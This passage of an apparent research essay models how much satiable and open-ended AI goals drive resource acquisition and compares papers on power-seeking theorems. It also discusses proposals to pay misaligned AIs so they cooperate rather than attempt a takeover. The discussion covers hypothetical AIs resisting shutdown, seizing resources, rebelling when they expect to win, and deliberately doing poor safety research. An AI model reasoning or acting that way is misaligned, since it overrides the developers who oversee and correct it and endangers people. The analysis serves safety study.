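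They can save this surplus, give it away or avoid earning it, for example by leaving half of their machines switched off. As with the satiated planner, the utility function does not determine which they choose. After 300 years, the outcomes are very different:

| AIs' behavior | Human consumption share | Human wealth share |
|---|---|---|
| Never satiated, as in the earlier example | 5% | 1.2% |
| Satiated; save the surplus | nearly 100% | 0.12% |
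| Satiated; give the surplus to people | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Satiated; never earn the surplus | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If satiated AIs save, they own half of all wealth after about 132 years, two decades sooner than AIs with unbounded preferences. They spend almost none of their wealth, so it grows at almost the full 10 percent a year, while people's wealth grows at 6 percent. In the long run, people's share of consumption approaches 100 percent while their share of wealth approaches zero.

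The AIs' fortune doesn't harm people as long as the interest rate stays at 10 percent and the AIs' machines use nothing that people need. If the AIs gave it all to people after 300 years, people's wealth would rise about 800-fold. But people would have no right to the gift, and the AIs could use the fortune for something else if their goals changed. A consumption tax would raise very little from the AIs, even though they would own almost all the wealth.

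An AI that has not yet reached its satiation point may save even more. Suppose the AIs want 1 unit a year, ten times what they earn at first, and their utility from consuming x units a year is min(x, 1). Each bit of consumption up to 1 unit a year adds the same utility, so they gain by postponing all consumption as long as the return is above their discount rate. They consume nothing for 23 years, until their income has grown to 1 unit a year, and then consume 1 unit a year forever.

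### Agents that value wealth itself

An owner may also save because it likes being wealthy. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, gives the owners of capital the utility

log c + φW

where c is consumption, W is wealth and φ (phi) is the strength of their desire for wealth. (Caballero writes θ for φ, but it has nothing to do with curvature.) The owners are people, and the model is about stock market valuations, but the formula could also describe an AI.

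Once the owners' wealth has stopped growing, their consumption and the interest rate are

c = ρW/(1 + φW) and r = ρ/(1 + φW)

Let ρ be 4 percent and φ be 0.01. Owners with 100 units of wealth consume 2 units a year, and owners with 900 units consume 3.6. However rich they become, they never consume more than ρ/φ, or 4 units a year. Someone who looked only at their consumption might conclude that they were satiable.

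Satiated AIs lose nothing by giving away their surplus, so a very small payment or a slight concern for people could persuade them to do so. Owners with Caballero's preferences lose the same amount of utility with every unit they give away. They also push down the interest rate for everyone else. When they have 100 units, the rate is 2 percent, and people with logarithmic utility who discount the future at 4 percent would run down their savings by 2 percent a year.

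A single owner that never has enough can change the whole economy's division of income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, starts from consumers who like to have some things made or performed by people, such as concerts. Their utility is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work they buy. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much utility as human work, but utility from both is bounded. If L stays at 1 while machines multiply, workers receive about 9 percent of all spending at K = 1, 52 percent at K = 5 and 99 percent at K = 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, and people spend their money on each other's work.

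This result fails if one owner keeps finding uses for capital. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who can turn each unit of capital into a happy artificial mind and values every such mind equally. If that person accumulates enough capital, capital's share of income can rise to 1 even though everyone else is satiated. An AI with an open-ended goal could have the same effect. Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will probably not keep labor's share of income high in the long run.

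### Markets with satiated agents

The first welfare theorem does not guarantee that a market will deliver a satiated AI's surplus to people who want it. The theorem assumes that buyers are well informed and that every agent always wants a little more of something, which a satiated AI does not.

The proof shows why the assumption matters. Suppose a different distribution of goods would make one agent better off and nobody worse off. The agent who gains could not have afforded its new goods, or it would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their income, since otherwise they could have bought those goods and spent the difference on something slightly better. The new distribution would therefore cost more than everything in the economy is worth, which is impossible. But a satiated agent has nothing better to spend the difference on, so the proof fails.

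Suppose an AI owns 100 units of energy and can use only 10, while a person owns 5 units and wants more. If the AI keeps its 100 units, supply equals demand at any positive price, and neither has a reason to do anything else. Yet the person could use the AI's 90 idle units without making the AI worse off. If the AI puts those units up for sale, no price makes supply equal demand, because the person has nothing to pay with at a positive price and wants more than is available at a price of zero.

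Economists handle such cases with a concept called equilibrium with dividends. Allouch and Le Van (2008) explain in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers* that satiated agents leave part of their budgets unspent, and others receive this money as extra income. At a price of 1, the AI has a budget of 100 and spends 10. The person receives the other 90 as a dividend. Together with the 5 units they already own, this gives them a budget of 95, which buys 95 units. All the energy is then in use.

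Allouch and Le Van point out that somebody has to pay out these dividends, which is costly and goes against the idea of a decentralized market. They prove that, under some technical conditions, ordinary prices can balance supply and demand without dividends if each satiated agent would be equally content with some amount larger than it could ever get through trade. The AI in the example meets this condition because it is as happy with 1,000 units as with 10. But the resulting balance is the wasteful one, in which the AI keeps all 100 units.

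Agents cannot hoard where something limits how much each can hold. *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences* (Mas-Colell, 1992) mentions lotteries for indivisible objects. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example of this kind from 1979. Three agents share one unit of good A and two units of good B, and each must end up with one unit in total. Each starts with a third of a unit of A and two thirds of a unit of B. Two of them like A twice as much as B, and the other wants only B.

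If A costs more than B, the two agents who prefer A can each afford only the third of a unit of A they already have. The agent who wants only B offers its own third of A for sale, and nobody can buy it. If A costs no more than B, the two agents who prefer A each want a whole unit, and there is only one. Dividends solve the problem by giving these two agents the money that the third has left over after buying B, so that each can afford half a unit of A.

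Dividends in a single currency do not always work, for instance when some agents own nothing that others will pay for. Braverman and colleagues prove that a solution always exists if goods can be priced in several currencies, each infinitely more valuable than the next. The outcome is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing.

These solutions deal with a single round of trade. An AI that can save could spend its surplus on more machines, even though it would gain nothing from them, and there would then be no unspent money to pay out as dividends. A government that wanted people to receive the surplus would have to tax the AI's wealth or limit how much it could own.

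### Does a falling share matter?

Zvi thinks how much people consume matters most, and would gladly accept a thousand times as much consumption, with no aging or death, in a world where others own galaxies. By that standard, people in the 300-year example have little to complain about. After 300 years, the AIs own about 80 times as much as people do, so a yearly tax of only 0.1 percent on the AIs' wealth would triple human consumption.

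Zvi reports that Patel disagrees and considers extreme inequality hard to justify even if everyone is rich. The economist Tom Holden thinks inequality matters in consumption but not in wealth, so he prefers taxes on consumption. The investor Paul Graham worries that the rich will turn their wealth into political power by influencing elections, buying pardons or taking over the news media. Zvi accepts this as a good argument against ignoring inequality.

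Part of the disagreement depends on what people want to buy. If factories can make as much of a good as anyone will pay for, a person's share of total spending hardly matters. In Caballero's model, for example, workers receive a smaller share of income once the economy has accumulated a lot of AI capital, but their wages are higher. The share does matter for a beach, a historical artifact or farmland, because the richest bidders set the price.

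A person's share also matters in contests, where the effect of spending depends on how much the other side spends. Trammell's examples include weapons, cybersecurity, lawsuits, marketing and political persuasion. Suppose people and AIs are on opposite sides of a lawsuit, each side spends the same fraction of its wealth on lawyers, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In the 300-year example, people's chance of winning falls from 99 percent to 1.2 percent, even though they can spend 66 million times as much on lawyers as before.

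Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital as well as the income from it, so that "real power" remains widely spread along with income. Power and income can be distributed very differently if satiated AIs save their surplus. People in that economy do almost all the consuming, so it isn't worrying by Holden's standard. But they own about a thousandth of the wealth, which is the situation Graham fears.

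## Does an agent with a satiable goal still seek resources?

An agent that wants a fixed amount of something can still gather much more, because extra resources help it make sure of getting that amount. Unlike the satiated AIs described so far, an agent has a use for a surplus if it is unsure whether it has reached its goal or expects someone to interfere. How much it takes then depends mostly on what it must give up to get the extra resources.

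### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracts these "drives." Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas people also do things like file tax returns to avoid trouble, which we wouldn't normally call a drive.

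In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, since it can't win games while unplugged. Its utility function gives no weight to people's lives or property, so nothing in it counts against these plans.

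Only some of these steps depend on the robot wanting to win as many games as possible. Suppose it wants to win 100 games and cares about nothing else. After 60 wins, it still resists being unplugged and wants enough computing power to win the other 40. Resources beyond that are of little use to it, whereas a robot with an open-ended goal could use them to play more games at once. After the hundredth win, the robot with the 100-game goal doesn't care whether anyone unplugs it, as long as it is sure it has counted correctly.

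Omohundro (2009) says in *AGI-08 Talk* that more space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals. For a satiable goal, extra resources help only up to a point.

The parts of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis depend on different assumptions. An agent has a reason to survive and to keep its goal unchanged as long as that goal concerns the future. Greater intelligence is enormously valuable to an agent that has a "fairly unbounded" goal and could become the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Intelligence may be worth little to an agent that can get reliable advice from experts.

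*Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting the psychology of domineering men onto machines. But Bostrom also holds that intelligence and goals are separate. The chess robot takes resources only because they help it win, not because its goal is to dominate anyone.

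### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argues that giving an AI a limited goal may not stop it from seeking resources. His example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still have miscounted, or some of the clips might not meet the specifications. It can test for faults and correct any it finds, then test again to be surer. Each test adds less confidence than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for the tests, as long as it has nothing better to do. According to *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom's 2014 book makes the same point about ten paperclips.

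Bostrom adds the condition that acquiring resources has no relevant cost to the agent. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that an agent with R units of resources succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kR), where k = 0.1. Each extra unit then removes about a tenth of the remaining chance of failure. If success is worth 1 and each unit costs the agent c, it maximizes

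1 − e^(−kR) − cR

One more unit raises the chance of success by about k·e^(−kR). The agent stops when this gain has fallen to c, so it acquires

R = ln(k/c)/k

When each unit of resources costs 0.001, the agent acquires about 46 units and accepts a 1 percent chance of failure. Making resources a hundred times cheaper only doubles its demand, to about 92 units, and lowers the chance of failure it accepts to 0.01 percent.

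An agent with a linear goal reacts much more sharply to the difference in cost. If it gains 0.0001 from every unit, it takes nothing at the higher cost and everything it can get at the lower one.

The limited agent's demand also depends on how quickly the chance of failure falls. If each remaining fault is harder to find than the last, the chance might fall only as 1/(1 + kR). The agent then acquires (√(k/c) − 1)/k units:

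| Cost per unit | Failure falls exponentially | Failure falls slowly | Linear goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 92 | 990 | no limit |
| 0.000000001 | 184 | 99,990 | no limit |

A finite demand can still be large compared with the economy. If there are 100 units in total, an agent that takes 46 leaves people 54, and one that takes 92 leaves them 8. If there are 10,000 units, either agent leaves people more than 99% of the total.

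An agent that cares only about 32 paperclips doesn't mind using up energy, so it is unclear what the cost, c, of taking resources would be. Taking them would have a cost if it could provoke people into shutting the agent down, or if the agent had other goals that needed the same resources. Otherwise, c is zero and the agent's demand for resources has no limit.

Bostrom expects the cost of resources to keep falling as technology improves. If that cost halves every ten years, the agent in the table's second column never stops expanding, but it adds only about 7 units per decade.

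A self-copying space probe changes this because the agent has to build only the first one, and the copies then collect resources across much of the observable universe. Suppose the agent already has 92 units, so its chance of failure is 0.01 percent. It launches the probe if it would lose less by doing so than it would gain by removing that small risk, and it then takes everything within reach. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could have a reason to do this, because it could use the resources for computers and defenses.

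Ordinary discounting doesn't prevent such expansion. Bostrom points out that an agent that gives little weight to the benefits of a probe launched in 100 million years gives equally little weight to the resources needed to launch it.

Giving the goal a deadline might work better. If the goal is for 32 paperclips to exist at noon tomorrow, nothing the agent does after noon can affect whether it succeeded. Bostrom notes that, in standard models, information has no value if it will never affect a decision, so the agent has no reason to check the clips after noon. It could still gather a lot of resources before then, and it might keep gathering them afterwards if it also wanted certainty for its own sake.

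### Agents that settle for good enough

People don't keep checking forever. The economist Herbert Simon said they satisfice, meaning they choose an option that is good enough and move on. A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 12* recommends designing AI to do the same, and another suggests that the AI should need to be only 89 to 95 percent certain. In the illustration, where the chance of failure falls exponentially as resources increase, a 95 percent chance of success takes 30 units, whatever they cost.

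A satisficing agent doesn't need unlimited resources, but it doesn't necessarily have a reason to avoid them. Plans that use 30, 300 or 3 million units all meet its threshold. An agent that chooses the acceptable plan that needs the fewest units uses 30, while one that chooses the first acceptable plan it finds might use any amount. One acceptable plan might be to build a second AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. Omohundro warns of a similar evasion, in which an AI that is averse to changing its own code builds other agents to run the changed code.

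Another reader proposes limiting the energy the AI can use, counting all activity under its control. Checking would then use the same budget as making paperclips, so the checking would have to end. With a budget of 50 units, the agent in the illustration could reach at most a 99.3 percent chance of success. The hard part would be deciding what counts as under the AI's control, for example if the AI hired a company to do the checking.

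### One goal that never runs out

If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI with many goals will want all the universe's remaining resources if even one of those goals is unsatisfied. The website adds that messier goals make it more likely that at least one is open-ended, meaning it can never be fully satisfied. For example, if each of 20 goals independently had a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one was. With 50 goals, the chance would be 92 percent.

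An agent with one open-ended goal does always prefer more resources if they are free. If they aren't, its demand depends on how much weight the goal has. Suppose that the agent has met all its other goals, and that y units spent on the last one add w·log y to its utility, where w is the weight. An extra unit is worth w/y, so the agent stops at y = w/c:

| Weight of the open-ended goal | Cost 0.001 | Cost 0.00001 | No cost |
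|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100 | no limit |

If the last goal is linear instead, the agent takes everything when w is above c and nothing when w is below it. The website's conclusion therefore follows for arbitrarily small weights only if extra resources are free.

The website compares AIs with people who destroy the habitat of chimpanzees. Most of these people have nothing against chimpanzees, but they want land and wood, and they can take the habitat without giving up any land they already have. Similarly, an AI would give up little by leaving people alone, but it would need some reason to give up even that.

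An AI with many unpredictable goals might have a reason not to take people's land, because one of those goals might be to let them keep it. If the AI gained 0.001 from using a farm and lost 0.002 from evicting the farmer, it would leave the farm alone. However, such a goal may be less likely than an open-ended one, because goals can be open-ended in many ways and only a few kinds would protect people. According to the website, even an AI that wanted to keep people around would probably be bad for them.

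Another of the website's examples is an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. It might use extra energy to make sure the car is red, and build defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue. If the danger stayed the same every year, this would take few extra resources. Suppose the yearly chance of failure is e^(−0.1R), where R is the amount of resources used to protect the car. Then 138 extra units would keep the total risk over a million years about as low as the original risk for one year. The AI might need far more if it had to defend the car against an opponent that kept growing.

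An AI that needs few resources for its own goals could still be dangerous. According to the website, it might treat people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems might also make the Earth uninhabitable, because it would extract resources here first and might not care enough about people to avoid harming them.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

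Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains a simplified form of their model. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one, with later rewards discounted. Its power in a state is

Power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V − R]

V is the total discounted reward the agent can get by acting optimally from that state on, and R is the reward for the state itself. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and γ is the weight of a reward one step later.

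For example, an agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever. An agent at the door of a room can move to any of three states inside and stay there. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent's power is 0.5 when it is off, which is the average of one reward, and 0.75 at the door, which is the average of the best of three.

Turner and colleagues take a set of rewards and count the ways of assigning them to states, without assuming that all rewards are equally likely. Roughly, if the futures available in one place include a relabeled copy of those available in another, at least as many assignments favor the first place as the second. Suppose the four states in the example have four different rewards. The highest reward is in the room in 18 of the 24 possible assignments, so three quarters of them favor staying on.

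Satiable goals weaken this result because they make many states equally good. Suppose the reward is 1 in every state that meets the agent's goal and 0 elsewhere, and that three of the four states meet the goal. In three quarters of the possible reward assignments, being off meets the goal, so the agent is indifferent to being switched off. In the remaining quarter, it prefers to stay on. The agent never prefers being switched off, so the theorem still holds, but most of these agents would have no reason to resist.

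The theorems are about keeping options open, not taking resources from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

### Comparing power without knowing the goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves more general results for agents that maximize expected utility. In the model, an agent makes a series of choices that lead to one of a finite number of outcomes, and it has more power in a situation where it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Its utility function is random, with no outcome favored in advance and no utility function ruled out except indifference between all outcomes.

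If one situation offers everything a second does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. This second result applies only if the agent can't completely rule out any outcome from the situation with fewer options, since an agent already certain of its best outcome would gain nothing from more power. Similarly, Bostrom's agent keeps testing its paperclips because it can't completely rule out a mistake.

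Real choices usually open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose that there are ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25 percent and leave the others at about 8 percent each. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, its expected utility is:

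| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine good outcomes) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent with a satiable goal, such as having 32 good paperclips, may be easy to satisfy because any outcome with that many is enough. It mainly wants protection against the few outcomes that fall short. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may care more about making the best outcomes more likely.

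The predictions are clearer for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, no situation is better than having it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects most such agents to find such power tempting unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. An agent that is easy to please is more likely to have good prospects already. If there are many powerful agents and none can hope for absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

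One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and were unwilling to defer to each other.

### From seeking power to disempowering people

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*. Gallow argues that if an AI's desires are random, we should think it no more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival or help it acquire resources. Gallow does find some biases, including, Thorstad reports, one toward keeping options open. But disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

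Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs much more than the usual statement of instrumental convergence. Even if power would help agents with many different goals, they might not pursue it, or might stop short of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

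Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems help explain why an AI that was trying to disempower people would resist being switched off, but not why it would try to disempower them.

Thorstad also questions whether we can predict behavior by counting reward functions. Suppose that instead of being switched off, the agent can enter "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states where it counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room has three, all with different rewards, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 97 percent of the possible assignments of rewards to states. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would go there, so developers could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland. But a sensible agent might regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, we can infer little about what the agent will do from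 the number of states, and the same is true when the alternative is being switched off.

AI systems also don't get their goals at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives another possible utility function, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of functions that favor crime without making Thorstad much more likely to commit a crime. Training similarly makes some goals more likely than others.

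Training can also go wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad thinks language models understand human values too well to make such mistakes easily, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected this plan when asked. But the model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could carry out the plan.

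Thorstad's objections show that the theorems do not establish a catastrophic risk, but they don't show that the risk is low. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe either, but points out that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Tarsney thinks it would be most useful to know how likely such an AI is to seek power when its chance of success is small and the consequences of failure would be serious.

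### Resources through trade

An AI that wants more resources can get them without stealing. Omohundro's list of ways to get resources from others starts with trade, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. People also want resources, and most get them by working and trading, partly because crime is risky.

Cheaper resources lead the paperclip agent in the illustration to buy more but give it less reason to steal. If resources cost 0.001 per unit, it buys 46 and has a utility of 0.944 after paying. Suppose it could instead try to seize everything, which would make its paperclips certain if it succeeded and leave it with nothing if it failed. It would try only if the chance of failure were below 5.6 percent. If resources were a hundred times cheaper, buying them would give it a utility of 0.999, and it would try to seize everything only if the chance of failure were below 0.1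 percent.

Trade is much less likely to satisfy an agent with a linear goal. If it could get 1 percent of all resources by trading, it would try to seize everything unless the chance of failure were above 99 percent.

The chance of failure also depends on whether anyone can stop the agent, so trade becomes less attractive as AIs become more powerful than people. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates only because cooperation is useful would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Omohundro proposes giving AIs cooperative goals and creating laws and ways to enforce them.

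Korinek warns that even lawful trade can leave people with too little if machines outbid them. If the paperclip agent buys 92 of an economy's 100 units, people are paid for those units but have only 8 left to buy.

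## How much would it take to keep an AI from seizing everything?

The models of saving assume that courts protect everyone's property. An AI that might be able to overpower the courts could try to take everything instead of working for pay. Whether people can afford to pay it enough to prefer working depends mainly on its utility function. An AI with one kind of bounded utility would give up a 50% chance of ruling the world for a few hundred dollars, while one with linear utility might want nearly everything.

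### The price of cooperation

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill model a misaligned AI's choice of whether to rebel. Such an AI currently has little to lose by rebelling, because developers would modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued its own goal. Thornley and MacAskill propose that developers promise the AI a payment, which it could spend on nearly anything it likes but would forfeit if it rebelled and failed.

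Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. Success gives it everything, an amount W, and failure leaves it with nothing. If the AI values resources linearly and is sure that people will pay, they must offer it more than half of W. If it sees only a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise, the offer x must satisfy 0.51x > 0.5W, so x has to be more than 98 percent of W. Such a payment could also make the AI rich enough to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer.

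Now suppose the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−αw), where w is its wealth in dollars and α is 0.01. Owning everything has a utility of almost exactly 1, however large W is, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperating has an expected utility of

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

This is above 0.5 if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51, which means that

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.18

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. Thornley and MacAskill concede that it may seem silly to prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe. The AI has this preference because $394 already gives it 98 percent of the utility it could ever have.

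More generally, let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay, and q its estimate of the chance that a seizure would succeed. It cooperates if p(1 − e^(−αx)) > q, or

x > (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q))

This has a solution only if p is greater than q. A promise of unlimited wealth is worth at most p to the AI, so if q is at least as large, no offer is enough. The table shows the smallest sufficient offer in several cases:

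| Chance that seizure succeeds | Chance of payment | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 | Linear AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | $2 | $20,000 | 2% of everything |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | $811,000 | 56% of everything |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | $3.93 million | 98% of everything |
| 98% | 99% | $460 | $4.60 million | 99% of everything |
| 99% | 99% | none | none | none |

Making α 10,000 times smaller makes the payment 10,000 times larger. (Thornley and MacAskill round the $3.93 million up to $3.94 million.) An AI with α = 0.000001 has almost linear utility when little is at stake, and considers $1,000 for certain about as good as an even chance of $2,001. Small bets would therefore reveal very little of the curvature that makes the AI affordable to pay.

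The $394 is the present value of all future payments. If the AI discounts the future at 10 percent a year, it equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. For an AI that produces 100 tokens, or fragments of text, per second, that wage is about 0.1 percent of what leading companies charge for the same amount of text from their best models. With α = 0.000001, the wage is about $1,000 a day.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more than the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's preferences and because future AIs may deserve a decent wage. But a larger offer can't make up for the AI's doubt that it will be paid. If the AI with α = 0.01 sees a 51 percent chance of payment, raising the offer from $394 to $39,400 lifts the chance of success above which it rebels from 50 percent to only 51. If people kept the offer at $394 but persuaded the AI that payment was 90 percent likely,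 that threshold would rise to 88 percent.

### Why this utility function

This AI has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that its choices between gambles don't depend on how rich it is. The standard utility function with curvature θ has constant relative risk aversion instead. An agent with that function treats a gamble over a given fraction of its wealth the same way however rich it is, so it accepts larger gambles in dollars as it gets richer.

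This would make an AI more expensive to satisfy as it saved its pay. Suppose that an AI keeps its existing wealth whatever happens, a successful rebellion brings $1 quadrillion, and the chances are again 50 and 51 percent. The offer must then be at least:

| AI's utility | If it already has $100 | If it already has $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 | $393 | $393 |
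| Constant relative risk aversion, θ = 2 | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Constant relative risk aversion, θ = 1 | $556 trillion | $666 trillion |
| Linear | $980 trillion | $980 trillion |

At θ = 2, people must always offer 50 times what the AI already owns. At θ = 1, the AI's utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize outweighs any fixed offer.

According to Thornley and MacAskill, constant absolute risk aversion is also easier to train. Trainers can reward the right choice between two gambles without knowing how much money the AI has, what it expects to earn later or whether it counts its copies' money as its own, which is otherwise true only of linear agents.

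Thornley and MacAskill argue that these preferences, though odd enough that a clever AI might reconsider them, are consistent with expected utility theory, so nobody can exploit them through a series of trades that leaves the AI worse off. The AI is also cautious about repeated bets. With α = 0.01, it refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, and it refuses a hundred such bets together, although they would bring an average gain of $2,500 and have less than a 2 percent chance of losing any money. Agents with other kinds of risk aversion may accept a long series of bets that they would refuse one at a time. Many copies of an AI with that kind of risk aversion might therefore all decide to take risks, because each would prefer that to a world in which all of them were cautious.

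### Too much caution and too many copies

A little risk aversion can make an AI safer, but too much can lead it to steal, because a very cautious AI prefers a small, nearly certain gain to a larger, less certain one. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of earning $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. At a risk aversion of α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has one of 0.09, so the AI cooperates. At α = 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing has one of 0.63, so it steals. The switch happens at an α of about 0.07. If the probability of being paid for cooperating were 90 percent, the switch would happen at about 0.24.

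The total cost also depends on how much each copy of an AI cares about money paid to the other copies. If every copy cares about that money as much as its own, a single wage of 10 cents a day is enough for all of them. If each cares only about its own, developers have to pay every copy, which Thornley and MacAskill recommend doing to be safe. Paying a million copies would cost about $39 million a year at α = 0.01 and $390 billion at α = 0.000001.

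### Paying for honest work

A misaligned AI might also do deliberately poor work, especially on research that could make a rebellion harder. Suppose that solving a problem honestly would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. Payment matters to it only in the 51 percent of cases in which rebellion would fail, so people must offer an amount x for which 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.01. The smallest such payment is about $2. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a linear AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe for the same work.

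People may not be able to tell whether the work is good until much later, but they could promise to pay once they know. If honest work on alignment would end the AI's hopes of rebellion, and the other numbers are as before, the AI does the work for $394 today or about $633 in five years. The delay costs little as long as the AI still thinks it is more likely to be paid for good work than to rebel successfully or get away with bad work.

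### Giving AIs the cheap things they want

Thornley and MacAskill want to shape AIs' preferences. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, instead proposes that developers find out which unintended preferences an AI already has and fulfill those that are easy to satisfy. If an AI wanted a high score from a grader, for example, developers could record that score without changing the model they deploy. If it wanted training to reinforce its behavior, they could train a copy and never use it. Some existing models may also want to avoid being retired or to keep publishing a blog.

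Mallen compares these wishes to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they couldn't eat otherwise, but hunger doesn't make someone a bad person, and a person who has eaten can think about other things.

To find a suitable payment, developers would give the AI real choices between a guaranteed reward and a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. Once they found a reward that the AI liked about as much as the gamble, they would provide that reward after every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control. An AI with only cheap preferences would then rebel only if its chance of success were above 0.99 times its confidence that developers would keep paying. Thornley and MacAskill's model has the same condition, with $461 giving an AI with α = 0.01 a utility of 0.99.

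Mallen expects several benefits. The AI would have less to gain from rebelling or helping outsiders, and less reason to hide its unintended preferences. If it also wanted to be helpful, it could stop chasing high scores and concentrate on good work, which would be most valuable in safety research that people can't easily check.

The AI might also become lazier, for example by giving up after its code had failed the same tests ten times. Developers could measure this and try to correct it with more training, but that might leave the AI wanting more than they could cheaply provide. They might also never learn what it wants. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 such a choice, it generally denied having such preferences.

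Some wishes are harder to grant than they sound. For example, an AI might want high scores only because they lead to long-term power, or it might want rewards that change the version of itself that does the company's most important work. Mallen doesn't propose granting wishes like these, or wishes to disable monitoring.

The worst case for the proposal is an AI that has an ambitious goal as well as easily satisfied preferences. Suppose the easily satisfied preferences account for 90 percent of its possible utility, and the other 10 percent comes from a goal it can reach only by taking over. If it is sure of its reward, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89, so it rebels when its chance of success is above 89 percent instead of 99 percent. The risk of losing the reward still deters it. But if it can sabotage something without getting caught, it doesn't risk the reward, so it acts on its ambitious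 goal. Mallen therefore wants evidence that an AI has no serious ambitions before developers satisfy its other preferences, although partial evidence may be enough if developers badly need its help with safety work.

### An AI that expects to win

Neither proposal restrains an AI that thinks it is more likely to succeed at a seizure than to be paid. Thornley and MacAskill, like Mallen, accept this limit for extremely powerful systems. They hope that less powerful AIs will come first, and that people can pay these AIs to reveal their goals, find security flaws and help align later systems. Even an AI that will eventually be extremely powerful might be unsure of success early in its training, when it can't tell whether an apparent opportunity to escape is a test.

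This works only if AIs become good enough at safety research before they become nearly certain of victory. An AI might also overestimate its chances. If it has a 10 percent chance of success but believes it has a 99.9 percent chance, it will probably rebel, and the rebellion may do people serious harm even if it fails.

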